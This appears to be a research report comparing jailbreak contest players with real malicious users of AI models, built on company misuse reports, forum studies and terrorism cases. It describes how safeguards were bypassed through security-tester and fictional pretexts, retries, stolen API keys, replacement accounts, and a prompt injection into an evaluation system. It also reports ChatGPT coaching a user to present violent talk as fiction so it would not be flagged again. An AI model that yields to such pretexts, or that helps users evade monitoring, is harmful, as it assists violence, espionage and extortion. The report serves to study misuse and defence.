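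A contest counts it as a failure when a player gives up on a model, which is correct for measuring how well the model resists attack. But here the refusal only delayed the attacker. The first model's safeguards would have protected the victims only if the second model had been too weak for the job.

Forum users often complain about weak models. Hughes and colleagues found that people turned to jailbroken open-source models that run offline, because a jailbreak keeps working on a model that nobody updates. These models were generally slower and much less useful than the leading commercial ones, and they needed powerful computers. Sellers also advertised several "dark AI" services supposedly built for crime, but people on the forums mostly discussed how to get free access to them. The sellers of one service eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get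 similar results with a known jailbreak.

Uncensored models are usually worse than the leading ones, and how much that matters depends on the task. Testing small apps for common mistakes evidently didn't require the best model. As open models improve, they will be good enough for more tasks, and refusals by the leading companies' models will prevent less misuse.

Chang points out that a model running on someone's own computer sends no prompts to a provider, which leaves investigators with little except network traffic. Logs on an offender's machine can show what the person did both before and after switching to a local model, so in this respect they are better evidence than bans. But people who choose local models for secrecy are presumably also less likely to leave their logs where Talos can find them.

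### Whether the offender's skill decides the result

Talos thinks an offender's results with AI depend largely on existing skill. Novices in its logs made things that technically worked but couldn't improve them. Experts built "astonishing capabilities", including systems for finding previously unknown software flaws in bulk. Hughes and colleagues found much the same on the forums, where AI saved experienced coders time but helped novices little. Most novices still did better with ready-made scripts.

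Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. Guru and colleagues found that an account holder's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of his risk score, and concluded that the people who gain the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

Talos judged what people had built and whether it worked, often by examining the tools and stolen data directly. The risk score that Guru and colleagues used doesn't show whether the tools worked. Suppose a beginner and an expert both ask Claude for a program to steal passwords. Both have a clear criminal purpose and both get dangerous code, so their scores could be close. If the beginner's program then breaks and he can't fix it, he differs from the expert in the way Talos describes, but most of his score was determined before that happened.

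Guru and colleagues sometimes treat the score as a measure of how much the AI helped, which brings them closer to contradicting Talos. They also report that removing skill from the score barely changes the ranking of the 832 accounts (rank correlation 0.96). But skill is only one part of the threat score, which makes up about a third of the total, so removing it would be unlikely to change the ranking much even if skill mattered a lot to what people achieved.

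Talos's evidence has a different weakness. It is a set of case studies, and its analysts estimated people's skill partly from the quality of what they had made, so skilled people would seem to get good tools. The clearest cases avoid this problem because the analysts could also judge skill from the questions people asked. For example, almost every request from the owner of the televisions showed his inexperience, whatever the quality of the software.

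The bulk mailer shows that a single grade for skill can be misleading. He was a mediocre programmer, and AI made up for much of that, but he already knew how email providers treat large senders, and that knowledge shaped the whole design. Anthropic grades technical sophistication, so it could easily miss the kind of expertise that matters most in fraud. On this reading, AI makes some skills, such as writing code, less valuable, but people still need the others.

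The OALABS attacker is the best evidence against Talos's view. He had little expertise and gave vague instructions, but Claude found the weaknesses and wrote the exploits, and he broke into at least 14 companies. This suggests that by 2026 a beginner could get much further than the forum discussions imply. But the logs contain no proof that he made any money. He may have sold the data elsewhere, or he may have got stuck at the stage where Claude could only give him a list of ideas.

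Talos has firm evidence of income in one case. A Turkish speaker used weak passwords to get into other people's file-sharing software and make their computers mine cryptocurrency. As many as 582 machines were connected at once, and records showed payments to his digital wallet. He used AI constantly to manage his servers, but the conversations Talos recovered don't show the AI building or deploying the mining software.

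## State-linked and organised criminal groups

Many of the offenders in Talos's logs carelessly left their files exposed, and several could not fix what the AI had built for them. Government hacking units and established criminal groups have more people and better discipline. Public knowledge of their AI use comes mainly from companies' misuse reports, which select notable cases and so do not show how common such groups are. The reports are still useful for comparing the strongest malicious users with the strongest players.

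### About thirty targets and one false story

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group was collecting intelligence and broke into a handful of its targets.

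People picked the targets and built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the next step. According to Anthropic's shorter post of the same title, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

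Anthropic based its estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It doesn't define a unit of work, so the figure is rough, and it presumably includes work that Claude did badly. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators, unlike contest players, who have a judge, had to check its results themselves.

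The group got round Claude's rules by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences, and the framework presented each job as a routine technical request. Talos found the same combination among much less capable offenders. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group spent on its story, but places the deception at the start of the campaign, before the AI did most of its work. The group's own programming went into connecting Claude to ordinary open-source hacking tools.

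So a well-funded state group apparently got by with a pretext that a beginner could have thought of. Such groups may still be able to produce cleverer ones, and this group would have had the staff and money to look for another if the first had failed.

The pretext worked until the group's sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it. At the peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) The company then took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so its length is unknown. Contests mostly test whether a model or filter blocks a given attack, but here the model complied and Anthropic stopped the campaign by monitoring traffic over time.

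Anthropic is the only source for all of this. Its full report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that an outside investigator could check, though the company published such traces for several groups in September 2026.

### Rebuilding malware until nothing detects it

Anthropic assesses that one of those groups, GTG-20006, spies for Russia. It says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

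The group wanted military and diplomatic information, above all about Ukraine and drones. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and live operations. The hackers copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. They also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. To reach some people indirectly, they broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that tried to install malware.

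Anthropic doesn't give start and end dates. The amount of work suggests months, and Microsoft had already described the hotel method in July 2026.

AI took part in every stage. Automated workflows registered web domains, sent phishing emails, watched for recipients who fell for them, and renewed stolen login tokens on a schedule. People chose the targets and otherwise mostly edited the workflows' standing instructions.

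Agents also monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware. When a product flagged a program, the agents altered and rebuilt it until nothing detected it. A good contest player similarly changes an attack on a model until it works. But GTG-20006 was trying to get past antivirus software, so a contest about Claude's refusals would not have recorded any of this activity.

Anthropic's account of this group mentions no jailbreak, pretext or refusal. Most of the requests may have looked like ordinary programming and system administration, or Anthropic may have left out a method it didn't want others to copy. The account reflects what Anthropic chose to report, so it doesn't show that the group got round the rules without effort.

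### A dozen routes to an unreleased model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group motivated by money, used to break into hotel booking and financial technology companies. After stealing about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, it tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data.

The group then injected malicious instructions into the automated system that an AI vendor used for evaluations, which exposed the credentials the system held, including keys to several companies' models. Players practise this kind of attack, called prompt injection, in Gray Swan's contests. The group used the stolen keys to keep attacking the vendor and other targets.

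Next it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, reusing one method that had worked, with slight changes for each company. Dziemian and colleagues found similar behaviour among contest players, who discovered templates they could reuse across many scenarios with small changes.

The division of labour also resembled that in the espionage cases. A person wrote a file for each target and launched a workflow in which agents searched for weaknesses in parallel. A second system, based on an open-source testing platform, attacked live websites without supervision. The group had also automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks.

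The group's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took, beyond the four days of attacks on AI companies, or why the group wanted the model. The group may have wanted a more capable model, or something rare to sell.

In Anthropic's account, the group first had to get access to the model, and persuading it to misbehave would have come later. Anthropic gives its bounty hunters access to Claude, so they never face the first obstacle. When players test a model before its release, their results show what someone with access could do. If outsiders can't get access, as here, those results overstate the danger from them. After a public release, lack of access no longer stops outsiders.

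### What state-backed groups ask Gemini for

Google can compare what people ask its model, Gemini, with what its subsidiary Mandiant finds when it investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a series of reports on both. The February edition covers groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia in the last quarter of 2025, and describes much more routine behaviour than Anthropic's case studies do. APT41, a Chinese group, gave Gemini the instruction pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples. APT42, an Iranian group, supplied a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would probably respond to.

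Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. Gemini refused when the group tried to create things that broke Google's rules, but UNC795 evidently still found the model worth using. A jailbreak contest would score those refusals as a complete defence, but they removed only part of the help UNC795 got from Gemini, and Google doesn't say how large a part.

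Some groups did try to get round the rules, usually by claiming to be experts. APT31 said it was a security researcher trying out a tool, then asked for help with test results on specific American targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar approach by another group in May 2026. It called this a simple form of prompt injection, but in this report's terms it is a jailbreak by pretext. Google doesn't say how often these claims worked.

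In the same edition, Google said that attackers had not achieved breakthroughs in bypassing the core security logic of the leading models. That fits Anthropic's cases, in which the hackers relied on false stories, stolen access and a lot of ordinary engineering. However, Google has a product to defend, and its claim does not rule out many smaller failures.

APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. The volume resembles that of a determined contest player, but APT45's goal was not to get around the model's rules.

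Automation had increased by September 2026. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) describes a China-linked group that tried to use Gemini to build a system that would carry out the early stages of a break-in with little human help. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a financially motivated attacker who went further. He took over an organisation's cloud servers, gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of instructions, and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours.

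John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mainly target known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

Part of the contrast between the two companies comes from what they choose to publish. Anthropic writes up striking operations at length, while Google also includes groups that did little more than ask for explanations. Google says malicious users most often use chatbots for research and troubleshooting, as other users do. Neither company says how many state-backed users it has found, so GTG-20006 could be one such group in five or one in 500.

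The September 2026 cases also come from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models was one of distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The published cases therefore provide little evidence of how well a state group would do against the safeguards that contests and bounties now test.

### Stolen keys

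In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking political hacker whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. He worked for a month without paying for any AI by using other people's *API keys*, the strings of characters that tell an AI company which customer is making a request and whom to bill. He wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys their owners had left exposed and checked which ones worked. It then switched between the working keys, so his requests mixed with those of the rightful owners.

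He got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic saw him target. With Claude's help, he also built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with the political movement he opposed. It contained tens of millions of rows of data, some from his own break-ins and some from older leaks.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, used stolen keys for the same purpose. One attacker used a single victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Using a stolen key saves money and makes the attack look like the key owner's work. Players don't need this cover because they attack with the organiser's permission.

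The thefts supply a resale trade. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on Google's study of this trade, in which one group breaks into companies and another sells the stolen access to subscribers. A service called Jet Night offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need about 16,000 subscribers to earn that much in a month.

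Those calls averaged at least 17 per second. At that rate, the supplier would have matched the total attempts of the most active player on Dreadnode's Crucible platform in about 36 minutes. The comparison is loose, because many customers probably shared the stolen keys and most of their requests may have needed no jailbreak. But it shows how heavily a criminal service can use a model before a key's owner notices the charges.

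### Replacement accounts

Players can fail repeatedly without losing their accounts, but this gives them less of an advantage over an organised group, which can replace banned accounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that underground sellers offer access to leading models at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut the price of a $200 subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the first account.

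Other groups create their own supply of accounts. Google saw UNC6201, a Chinese group, try to use a public script that automatically registers premium accounts, bypasses bot checks, and then cancels the subscriptions. Another Chinese group, UNC5673, used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Anthropic, a lone operator in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. One reseller that Anthropic banned in May 2026 regained access within days.

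Bans still cause attackers trouble. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026), a Japanese article on Google's September findings, reports that the average price of AI accounts on the forums Google watches more than doubled in 2026. There were also many more buyers and sellers, so rising demand may explain the increase as well as bans do.

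Criminals also cheat one another. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their login details for resale. A newcomer may therefore pay for a model that isn't Claude and lose his own account, whereas someone with good suppliers can replace a banned account for little money.

A group can also operate without using an AI company's services. ynet's *גוגל* ("Google"), an Israeli article on the September findings, reports that the Chinese espionage group UNC6508 breaks into organisations' cloud systems and runs open-weight models there, so the victim pays for the computing. A hospital can't use attack success rates against Claude or Gemini to assess this kind of attacker.

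### Memory and patience

GTG-1002 had Claude keep files on what it had found, the passwords it had collected and each attack's progress. These files let the operators stop and resume days later without reconstructing anything, and they apparently handed some break-ins over to other teams. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. Google found a suspected Chinese group using a separate memory system to keep track of a victim's network while its agents moved from tool to tool.

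If attackers keep these records on their own machines, a ban does less damage because they can continue from a new account. Contest organisers count attempts or chats, which works when each attempt is independent but would work badly for a campaign in which later sessions depend on what earlier ones collected.

A person's patience also matters less when an automated search takes almost none of their time. Anthropic estimated its bounty hunters' effort in hours of their own time, but GTG-10007's agents kept searching for unknown software flaws while their owners were away. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

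Most of this persistence went into attacking the victims' systems or searching for access. No published account of these groups describes anyone working on a jailbreak for even an afternoon, although the companies rarely report how long jailbreaks take. The groups may have had no reason to work that long, since claiming to be a security tester or using an unguarded model was often enough. A weapons classifier that ignores such claims would give them a reason, but neither the misuse reports nor the bounties have measured how long they would then persist.

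## People seeking help with violence: extremists, lone attackers and biological misuse

State-backed hackers and criminal groups mostly want information or money. A much smaller number of people ask AI models for help with hurting or killing others. Whether players are good stand-ins for malicious users matters most for this group, because one success can kill many people and banning the account afterwards can't undo that. A contest's average success rate is much less useful for judging this risk than for judging harms that happen thousands of times a day, such as phishing, because a model could refuse almost everyone and still help the one person who goes on to attack.

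Researchers disagree about how much a would-be attacker needs from a model. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation, because carrying out an attack takes special knowledge and wanting to cause harm does not. A model that supplies the knowledge would then remove the main obstacle. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) counters that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle. Attackers also need materials and organisation, and groups that recruit locally have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. If that is right, a jailbreak player who gets a forbidden answer has shown only that one of several barriers is weak.

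### Far-right forums in 2023 and 2024

In early research on extremists and chatbots, researchers mostly tried out the chatbots themselves. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), a study for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), looked instead at what far-right users told each other. Molas and Lopes followed dozens of groups and threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit from late 2023 to the summer of 2024, and collected more than 100 posts with 7,082 replies, 5,552 photos and 816 videos. They kept 337 items, about one in forty, that mentioned AI, seemed to contain extremist images made with it, or gave tips on making them. They sorted the material by hand because extremists use a lot of jokes and coded language, which software tends to misread.

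Far-right users relied on methods that would have been familiar to the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. They replaced forbidden words with harmless-sounding words, wrote requests in other languages and hid messages inside ordinary-looking pictures. When someone got stuck, others tried different wordings until one worked. One user asked ChatGPT for a hypothetical account of someone who becomes a Nazi and then gets help to stop, and the answer described Nazi symbols, speech and ways to gain followers. Molas and Lopes warn that a recruiter could use this, though the request could also have come from someone who had no plan to recruit anyone.

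These users had different goals from players. They were mostly making propaganda, and many hoped that enough of it on popular sites would make far-right ideas seem normal. They also had to get the model's output past social network moderators, and some therefore altered their files so that the AI company could not trace them. They were more secretive than the hobbyists, too. Some expected the companies to be watching, so they told others not to share prompts in public and moved to private messages.

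Safeguards did get in their way. Several users complained that Microsoft's Bing image generator had banned them, and others that old methods had stopped working. One told the group to expect five to ten tries to get past Bing's filter. Some made their content with a less restricted tool, then posted it on the big platforms. Others asked someone else to make it for them, and sellers charged from $2 a post to $25 for five minutes of work. Molas and Lopes calculate that a seller could earn $2,400 a day, but that assumes eight hours of uninterrupted work at the top price.

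The study can't show how often extremists fail, because people who give up have little reason to post about it. It also contains no example of anyone using a chatbot to plan an attack, so it supports comparing players with propagandists but not with attackers.

### Boko Haram's AI teams

The best evidence on an armed group is a study published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge. It is based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. The former members said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, design explosives and fix weapons, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (2026).

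ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* (2026) reports that Islamic State operatives began training one Boko Haram faction in about 2023. They supplied laptops and paid subscriptions and taught ways to get round AI models' restrictions. Boko Haram's factions then set up teams of five to 20 people who put fighters' questions to the models. These teams resemble a professional red team more than any lone attacker does, because they had instructors, a budget and no deadline.

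Their methods were still simple. One commander called the restrictions manageable and said users could get past them by claiming to need the details for a film or something similar. If one model refused, the team tried another. Many questions needed no pretext, because a model has no reason to refuse advice on logistics or vehicle repair.

Juelich can't say whether any of this made Boko Haram more effective. She had no records from the AI companies and could not independently verify many of the former members' claims. One told her there was nothing they hadn't received an answer on. That suggests the models were willing to answer, but not that their answers were right. Another said the group used to send 200 fighters and had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). He also said the group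 had lost 60 men in one attack, which might have taught commanders the same thing. Most of the use dates from 2024, and the AI companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since then.

Tests on newer models suggest that the improvement is uneven. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases. DW reports that 32% of the requests produced usable information and that the models refused 57%. The remaining 11% or so presumably got answers of little practical value. In March 2026, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots they tested helped in more than half of their responses, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty,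 power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

These testers did not intend to attack anyone, so in that respect they are closer to players than to terrorists. Unlike contests, though, their tests show what a person with little jailbreaking skill gets from whichever model is available.

### Attackers who asked a chatbot

ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a database of that year's plots, in which attackers used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, picture the planned attack and refine their tactics. Police, prosecutors or journalists have disclosed what a few individuals typed into AI tools.

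In the first of these cases, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. Police displayed questions he had asked ChatGPT several days earlier, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. He had asked about explosives and about where to buy guns and fireworks along his route. ABC News (2025) reports that he was also trying to work out how much explosive he needed. He doesn't seem to have used a jailbreak. 3DTested noted that the questions police showed were in plain English, without the usual jailbreak wording. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT had given him information already on the public internet and had warned him against illegal acts. By that account ChatGPT helped him little, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so.

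The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 had asked a chatbot about explosives almost four months earlier. He did so three days before an acquaintance came to stay, according to the criminal complaint described in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025). The acquaintance stayed for about two weeks, and the two men ran experiments in the garage (Long Beach Post quotes the complaint). The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025) announced charges against the acquaintance for shipping and paying for large quantities of a chemical used in explosives. The bomber died in the attack, and four bystanders went to hospital.

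Prosecutors describe the chatbot questions as research and mention no jailbreak. The bomber also had an accomplice who allegedly supplied the materials, which fits the view that knowledge is only one of the barriers to an attack. It is hard to tell what the chatbot added to two weeks of practical work with another person.

A student in Zurich asked ChatGPT where to find children in the city, 13 days before he stabbed three five-year-old boys, according to the indictment as described in Realitatea's *Scenariu de groază orchestrat cu IA*. He later used both ChatGPT and Google to study human anatomy. A search engine could have answered these questions, and parents and medical students ask the same things every day, so refusing to answer would do far more harm than good.

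Some people frame requests about violence as fiction, and their reasons can be unclear. CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts said a teenager charged with the murders had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family. He may have chosen those words to avoid a refusal, or he may have been describing what he wanted.

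### Eight months before a school shooting

The fullest account of a violent user who got past safeguards is Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on material from the attacker's chat history and on several people who knew about it. She killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026.

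OpenAI shut down her account in June 2025 because she had used it to discuss scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees urged the company to alert the authorities, but it decided not to. She soon moved to a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after police had identified her as the shooter.

On the second account, ChatGPT advised her to avoid being flagged again by presenting violent talk as fictional or hypothetical. She used this pretext to get a story about a mass shooting that included estimates of casualties. When ChatGPT refused to help with a rifle part, she submitted the request again and got an answer, after a delay of perhaps a few seconds.

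Players often use fictional framing and repeated attempts, so her methods resembled theirs more than the Las Vegas attacker's did. Those techniques seem to have been enough for her. Her conversations about weapons went on for eight months, far longer than any contest. Unlike a bounty hunter, she came back whenever she had a new problem, much as other people use a chatbot for a hobby, and didn't spend that time trying to defeat the safeguards. A company is more likely to notice this kind of persistence by looking at an account over time than by examining single requests.

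A person may have helped her as well as the chatbot. US prosecutors have charged someone in Washington state with conspiracy to commit murder for allegedly giving her advice and money over Discord, a messaging service, during the last six months. The accused has pleaded not guilty. The court documents do not mention ChatGPT, so they do not show whether the person's advice or the chatbot's mattered more.

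Monitoring worked better in Győr, Hungary, in September 2026. Infostart's *Iskolai mészárlást tervezett a győri fiú, az FBI is közbeavatkozott* (2026) reports that an AI company told the FBI about a user who had threatened mass violence and discussed preparations and weapons with its chatbot. The FBI alerted the Hungarian authorities, who arrested a teenager at his home. He had stated his intentions openly, which made him easier to catch than someone with a good pretext. Contests don't test whether a company would report such a user, which for a lone attacker may matter more than whether the model refuses.

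Most attackers whose questions to AI are public asked directly, without trying a jailbreak. But this sample overrepresents direct questions, because police can easily find them on a seized phone and quote them at a press conference. An attacker who split up his questions carefully, or ran a model on his own computer, could have carried out an attack without anyone learning that he had used AI.

### The scientists in Anthropic's biological cases

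The lone attackers mostly wanted guns or ordinary explosives. Biological weapons could kill far more people, so Anthropic has a strong reason to look for anyone who might want one. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that it found concerning. None involved an untrained person trying to make a known weapon, which is the kind of attacker its bounty programme mainly represents. The users were working scientists, some of whom reached Claude through services that resold access.

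| Research | How users reached Claude | What the biological safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, possibly making it more harmful | A platform serving dozens of life scientists, through US servers | Blocked the grant application | Later, some editing of research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher, through US servers and a private email service | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help over several weeks |
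| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms, mainly as a source of medicines | One researcher in a state-supported programme | Largely did not block it | Help with a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them |
| Redesigning toxins | One researcher in a national programme | Largely did not block it | Research help and progress reports |

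These users did not behave much like players. They put most of their effort into hiding their location, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries, and some effort into hiding what they were doing. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in his progress reports vague. Later documents on the chikungunya work emphasized what the altered virus had lost rather than what it had gained.

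The chikungunya platform also partly shows how organised users react when a cover story fails to get their requests past a weapons classifier. Its developer built a system that sent the requests Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model, rather than spending months looking for a universal jailbreak. He tested the system to make sure none of those requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. He didn't need the cover story that had failed for virology, because the software looked harmless.

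The classifiers made a difference in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, older or smaller models with lighter safeguards, and Anthropic estimates that he got much less help than a stronger model could have given. But the classifiers let the last three projects through, by design in the case of the venoms and toxins. Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop novices, while these scientists were studying new compounds or, in the smallpox-related case, ways to weaken a virus. Those three cases would have had the same outcome even if no bounty hunter had ever beaten the classifiers.

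Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and their intentions remain unknown. The same research could lead to vaccines, painkillers or weapons. The chikungunya proposal worried Anthropic partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since capable people can make their requests look beneficial. It also points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist might therefore contribute to a weapon without intending harm.

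That warning is fair, but it makes the suspicion hard to disprove, because innocent research and well-disguised research look the same in a chat log. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to such states evade its controls, and says explicitly that they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

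The cases also reflect where Anthropic was looking. It banned both the venom researcher and the toxin researcher for using Claude from unsupported countries, so someone doing the same work in a permitted country might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to approved users, much as it verifies people who do riskier security work. But a state laboratory could presumably produce respectable credentials.

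### Why the most dangerous users are the hardest to study

The public evidence on chatbots and violent attacks in Europe and North America covers about a dozen plots over almost two years, far fewer than the attempts logged in any large jailbreak contest. Like other records of misuse, it leaves out people who gave up after a refusal, who would be the best evidence that safeguards work.

Companies hold records that could fill part of this gap but publish few of them. OpenAI kept the Tumbler Ridge conversations from the public, and what is known about them comes from journalists. Mother Jones examined a year of chat logs from the suspect in the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, in what it calls the first comprehensive analysis of how a mass shooter used ChatGPT. Anthropic says its September report was, to its knowledge, the first in which a private company published evidence of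 possible biological weapons misuse on its own platform. Interviews can also take years to get. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade before former members would talk to her about AI.

A company looking for these people has to pick them out from a great many harmless users. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. If the company's monitoring catches all ten but wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000, it will have about 10,010 accounts to review, and only about one in a thousand will belong to an attacker. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would leave reviewers with a similar problem. Many of the innocent accounts would belong to novelists, worried parents and jailbreak players.

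Contests can't fill the gap by recruiting more widely, since no organiser can knowingly invite someone who is planning a massacre. Molas and Lopes recommend less testing and more reading of extremist forums. Reading forums would improve the evidence on propagandists, who need an audience and ask each other for help in public, but it would have done little to reveal the Tumbler Ridge attacker's plans, which she discussed in private messages and with a chatbot.

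## People in both groups, and criminals who pose as players

Some extortionists probably take part in contests and bounty programmes, though no organiser would knowingly invite them. Other criminals only claim to be contestants or bounty hunters, because AI models often help people who say so. Criminals also use jailbreaks that others discovered. A comparison that treats players and malicious users as separate groups would miss these cases.

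### A student with a job interview and an extortionist with bounties

GTG-10007 is the Chinese-speaking group whose agents searched for software flaws while their owners were away. Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering in Hunan province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive cyber operations.

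Security contests try to attract students like this one, and companies recruit from the contests. Meanwhile the group was attacking about fifty organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The case shows that hackers can have the same training and ambitions as players, but Anthropic doesn't say whether either of the two students had ever entered a contest, or how much of the hacking they did themselves.

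A suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters collective is a clearer example of someone in both groups. He claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. His claim is Anthropic's only evidence of the two payments. He also seems to have gathered other people's bounty reports to learn about his targets. Anthropic lists bounties among the affiliates' sources of income, along with extortion and the sale of stolen access.

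If he was telling the truth, HackerOne's records would show him as a helpful outsider. Someone in his position can choose which flaws to report and which to exploit. A flaw that exposes a large customer database is worth far more to an extortionist than $5,000, so he would be likely to report the ones he had less use for. The companies would then underestimate what he could do. (Anthropic doesn't say whether he reported the flaws he had used to break in.)

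The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, although Anthropic's top bounty of $45,000 for a universal jailbreak may persuade some people to report one instead of selling it. An extortionist with two real payouts could easily have written an application that passed Anthropic's ethics screening.

Neither of these cases involves a contest or bounty for attacking AI models. Some people who win prizes for jailbreaks probably also commit crimes, but the evidence for this comes from ordinary hacking.

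### Honest and dubious bounty hunters in the same logs

In the logs it recovered, Cisco Talos found "a lot of actors" using AI for bug bounties or vulnerability research, but it gives no number. Some were clearly working within the rules. One had joined a private programme on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform. He had written the model an instruction file that listed the systems he was allowed to test, those that were off limits, and the payments for each class of flaw, from $100 to $1,600. The model helped him without objecting, and he ended up with more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report.

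Another person gave the model hardly any direction. He asked for serious flaws of every kind at once, complained about the results, and told it to be more creative. When the model found something, he pressed for a way to take control of the target. He also asked it to plant a backdoor, which an honest bounty hunter would have no reason to do. Sometimes repeating that he was working on a bug bounty was enough to make the model continue.

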